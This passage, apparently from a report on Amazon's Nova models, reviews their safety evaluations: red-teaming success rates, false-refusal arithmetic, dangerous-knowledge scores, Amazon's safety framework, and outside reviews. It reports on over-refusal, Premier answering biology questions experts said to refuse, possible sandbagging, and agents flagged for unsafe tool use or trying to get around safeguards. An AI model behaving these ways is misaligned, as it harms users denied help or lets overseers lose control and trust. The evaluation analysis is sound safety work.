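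The paper also shows why success rates need careful interpretation. Mehrabi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the image, so the classifiers' mistakes affected the measured success rate. The most effective version of the method succeeded 85% of the time against plain Stable Diffusion, but only 57% of its prompts were unique, compared with 98% for the earlier method. A high success rate may therefore mean that the attacker found one weakness and kept using it.

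Amazon doesn't say what checked Nova's responses. If the checker missed a certain kind of harm, the loop would discard the attacks that produced it and try different ones. The loop also starts from weaknesses that people already suspect, so it is probably better at finding problems related to known ones than at finding completely new ones.

### False refusals

A model that refused everything would pass nearly all of these tests but be useless, so a safety score means little without the rate of false refusals.

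Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can lead to many mistaken refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it will refuse about one harmful request and 20 harmless ones. Some of those 20 will come from nurses asking about overdoses or novelists writing about a murder. For a business, each mistaken refusal leaves a customer without help. AWS later gave approved customers a way to loosen moderation when their work involves sensitive material.

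According to Amazon Science, Amazon used small, targeted test sets to check whether the models adhered to each responsible AI dimension, and larger sets that imitate real use to measure false refusals. The larger size makes sense because measuring rare events takes more data. If the true false refusal rate were 1%, a test with 500 prompts would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as big as the rate itself, while 10,000 prompts would reduce it to about 0.2. Amazon also used its automated red teaming to look for false refusals.

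The Nova report gives no false refusal rate for any of the five models, though AWS later published a related figure for Canvas. Even if Amazon had reported that Nova Pro blocked 99% of harmful prompts, readers couldn't have told whether it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones or refused anything that looked slightly risky.

Amazon could also have measured how often filters block ordinary requests when it compared Canvas with rival image models. It used about 1,000 prompts meant to reflect what customers ask for, including landscapes, interiors and people. If either model's filter blocked a prompt, Amazon dropped that prompt from the comparison. On the remaining prompts, judges preferred Canvas to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 on image quality 54.5% of the time and preferred DALL·E 3 39.1% of the time.

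Dropping the prompts is reasonable for comparing pictures, since nobody can rate a picture that doesn't exist. But it means that refusals didn't hurt Canvas's results in the comparison, while a customer who asked for the same picture would have got an error message. Amazon must have known which prompts it dropped and which model had blocked them, but it didn't report how many Canvas had blocked. Because the prompts were supposed to resemble ordinary use, that number would have given a rough estimate of how often Canvas refused ordinary customers.

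## Safety figures published later and how outsiders judged the report

Amazon began publishing safety figures for Nova in 2025, mostly in documents about later models. Some of the figures also cover the original models, and one of these is a plain percentage, a type of figure missing from the Nova report.

### Over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts

Nova models responded safely, on average, to over 90% of 2,400 prompts from a private dataset, according to the service card for Nova Premier, which Amazon added to the family in April 2025 as its most capable model. The prompts try to draw out harmful content on subjects such as self-harm, violence and animal abuse. Amazon repeats the figure in the *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, a set of answers to the center's questions.

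The error formula that Amazon (2025) used for capability scores in the Nova report works here too. For a score of exactly 90%:

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,400 ) ≈ 0.012

That is 1.2 percentage points either way, a range of 88.8% to 91.2%. A score of exactly 90% would mean 240 unsafe answers, so the actual count is somewhat lower.

The margin covers only chance in which prompts ended up in the dataset, and other uncertainties are probably larger. The average could hide a weak model or a weak subject. If it covers Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier, three scores of 93% and one of 81% would produce it. A model could also fail half of a 100-prompt category and lose only about two points overall. Whoever judged the answers will have made some mistakes. There is also no matching rate of false refusals.

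The difficulty of the prompts matters too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes a public set of 100 blunt requests and lists it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from very good ones. If Amazon's prompts are similarly blunt, 90% is a poor result, but if they include cleverly disguised requests, it may be a good one. A comparison with other models would settle this, but Amazon's figure comes without one. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry group MLCommons, explains that the group generally grades chatbots relative to two of the safest small open models.

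### What Nova Pro knew about biology and hacking

In January 2026, Amazon published scores for the original Nova Pro on several tests of dangerous knowledge. The scores appear in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which assesses a newer model and includes Pro and Premier for comparison. Each score is the share of the test the model got right.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
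|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| VCT | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Cybench, without guidance | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as handling pathogens. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. ProtocolQA contains 108 laboratory procedures, each with a serious mistake added, and the model has to choose the right correction. BioLP-Bench also contains faulty procedures, but the model has to find and fix the mistake in its own words, and another language model grades the answer. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems in complex virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on it, even with internet access. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles,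 so Nova Pro's score of 0.025 means it solved one.

Nova Pro did well on textbook biology but poorly at troubleshooting experiments, a skill closer to what someone making a weapon would need. It scored below the experts on VCT, while both later models scored above them. Small differences in the table mean little, because Amazon's formula gives Pro's ProtocolQA score a margin of error of about nine points, and an earlier Amazon paper put Pro's BioLP-Bench score at 0.10.

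These scores measure a model's knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge with someone dangerous. A model that scores 0.48 on ProtocolQA and refuses to help a would-be poisoner is safer than one that scores 0.34 and helps. A low score is still somewhat reassuring, because a model can't provide information it doesn't have. But if Nova Pro refused to answer some questions because they looked dangerous, its score would understate its knowledge.

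### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It sets "critical capability thresholds" in three areas:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, going materially beyond what other public tools and research offer.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model could help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
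- **Automated AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI that poses severe risks.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold unless it has appropriate safeguards. This promise is a big improvement on the Nova report's paragraph about responsible scaling.

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement, though. They are written descriptions without scores, so somebody has to decide whether 0.48 on ProtocolQA is a sign of "material uplift". They are also high enough that a model that did 90% of the work of AI researchers would fall short of the third one, which requires full automation. Amazon can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it considers the model's safeguards good enough.

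### What Amazon disclosed about Nova Premier

In July 2025, more than two months after Premier's release, Amazon published an assessment of the model under the framework and concluded that it was "safe for public release". Unlike the Nova report, the assessment includes scores and thresholds and describes outside reviewers' findings, including unfavorable ones.

The most worrying result came from Nemesys Insights, which had also tested the original models. It chose 120 prompts about biology and had three experts score each response blind. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18%, and directly answered the remaining 65% (78 prompts), including 44 that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Amazon calls this a 61% false-negative rate, which implies that experts had marked about 72 prompts that way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and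 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded that Premier had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That is compatible with Amazon's verdict because the threshold is so high, but the abstract alone gives a much more reassuring impression.

Amazon's models handled most ordinary harmful prompts safely, as the service card's 90% indicates, but the most capable one answered most of the biology questions that experts thought it should refuse. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since a request for help with animal abuse is easy to recognise, while a question about growing a microbe may look just like a student's.

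METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research. It re-scored Premier's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or performed much worse than a reference solution. It also read logs from fictional high-stakes scenarios and saw no signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But Amazon's filters had been on during those scenarios, and METR recommended repeating some with the filters off to rule out "sandbagging", where a model appears less capable than it is. For its later judgement on Nova 2 Lite, METR again relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Such a review is a useful check on Amazon's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than tests METR designed and ran itself.

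The July assessment also measured how the original Nova Pro behaved. Amazon had an attacking agent invent 100 scenarios in which several copies of a model, with access to realistic tools, worked together or competed on a research project. Other models checked their conduct for problems such as unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards. These judges flagged 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents and 32.2% of the Premier agents. At least one agent was flagged in 33% of Pro's scenarios and 56% of Premier's, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

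Amazon attributes the gap to Premier's capacity for more complex interactions. That may be right, but the more capable model was still flagged more often. A flag is only a request for review, and Amazon doesn't say how many flags reviewers confirmed. It says that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. That is not very reassuring, because an agent can ignore many rules and still fall short of a threshold such as fully automating AI research.

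Amazon again disclosed more about Nova 2 Lite, which it presents as better than Premier at multi-step problems at a seventh of the cost. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, compared with eight experts in its exercise for the original models. The study found that the model improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, though it remained below the overall CBRN threshold. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for that subject. The model had already been on sale for eight weeks when the paper came out, and Amazon doesn't say whether it added the safeguards before the launch.

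### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest outside review of Amazon's disclosures. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. For Amazon, it assessed Premier, the company's flagship at the time. But Amazon's answers draw on the Nova report, including its descriptions of alignment training, the separate reward model and the filters, so the index is partly a judgement on Section 5.

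Amazon scored 39 out of 100 and came sixth, just below the average of 40.69. It had scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history, and 41 in 2024, when the average was 58. Amazon moved closer to the average in 2025 mostly because the average fell. The 2025 edition also added companies and made some indicators stricter, so totals from different years are only loosely comparable. The top three, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to businesses, as Amazon does, so that can't explain why Amazon disclosed so much less.

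Amazon did slightly better than most on risks and the measures against them. It received two of the five points for risks, three of the five for mitigations, and a separate point for its thresholds.

| What Stanford asked for | Amazon's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | Severe risks (CBRN, cyber, AI research), safety, fairness, robustness and privacy | 1 |
| Test results for most of those risks | Figures for severe risks and safety only | 0 |
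| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | Not released | 0 |
| Outside evaluators before release, with payment and terms | Names, and the fact that it pays them, but no terms | 0 |
| The parties it hired to evaluate risks | ActiveFence, Innodata, the Gomes Group, Nemesys, Deloitte and METR | 1 |
| The mitigations it used | A list covering training, filters and watermarks | 1 |
| Which risks each mitigation addresses | Training and filters matched to risks | 1 |
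| How well the mitigations work | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the mitigation tests | Not disclosed | 0 |
| How it protects the model's weights | An appendix to the safety framework | 1 |
| Risk thresholds | The three in the safety framework | 1 |

Amazon missed the point for risk results because it published figures for only two of the five risk categories it had named, one short of a majority. If Amazon ran the fairness benchmark BOLD on Premier as well, publishing that score might have earned the point.

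The undisclosed terms of Amazon's agreements with its evaluators may matter more. Stanford asked, among other things, whether a developer controls the release of its evaluators' results. Amazon confirmed that it pays these firms but did not say whether they can publish a bad result without its permission. Readers therefore can't tell whether the published findings are typical of what the evaluators found or a favourable selection.

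One of Amazon's answers shows why outsiders need to be able to repeat the tests. Amazon reported that Premier scored about 0.80 on a private set of hacking puzzles. Six months after the July assessment, it reported that Premier scored 0.025 without guidance on Cybench, a public set. The two sets presumably differ greatly in difficulty, but nobody outside Amazon can check the private one.

In its answers to Stanford, Amazon cited Premier's technical report for capabilities, and the service card and July assessment for risk results. A customer who reads only the main report on a Nova model could easily miss the safety figures.

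Like Amazon, most of the 13 companies did not earn the point for risk results. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did, although 12 companies published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability scores because they help sell models, but withhold evidence of risk because it could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but Anthropic and OpenAI face the same legal risk and published both risk results and evidence of how well their mitigations worked.

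The index measures openness, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Amazon won a point for disclosing that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body or AI safety institute. It lost another because its list of commitments to governments left out the White House pledge, which it had included in the Nova report.

AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gave Amazon's public summary of a later model's training data a C+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

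### Independent tests and published comment

There is little independent evidence about the original models. The earliest outside assessment came nine days after the launch, in *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models* (2024), a press release from Chatterbox Labs, which sells software for testing AI. Chatterbox tested leading models in eight categories of harm, including fraud, hate speech and self-harm. It reported that Anthropic's and Amazon's models gave no harmful responses in some categories, while every other model failed all eight.

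This is good news for Amazon, but it is hard to tell how good because the release omits the Nova models' names and scores. The detailed results are in a table on the company's website. The wording suggests that a model had to give no harmful responses to pass a category. If so, a model that gave one harmful response would get the same failing result as a model that answered every prompt.

Chatterbox later worked with Amazon on Nova 2. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, mentions the earlier assessment in a single clause, as proof of the "strength of Nova models", and gives no figure. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, also by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, explains that Chatterbox tested successive versions of Nova 2 but never showed Amazon the prompts, so Amazon could respond to general findings but couldn't train on the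 test. This avoids a weakness of the private benchmarks in the Nova report. The team found that adding more safety data didn't steadily improve the models' defences, partly because Amazon was also trying to avoid needless refusals.

Cisco's AI security leaderboard includes Micro, Lite and Pro alongside models from other developers, such as Anthropic and Google.

Researchers, journalists and forum writers have published very little about Section 5 itself. The most direct commentary comes from Amazon's own contractors, such as Berger at Alice.

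Amazon's rules may contribute to the silence. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, covers its models, but Stanford CRFM points out that participants must agree not to share their findings with any third party. Amazon also had no public policy on whether it would take legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith, so someone who warned the public about a serious weakness in Nova Pro could not rule out legal action.
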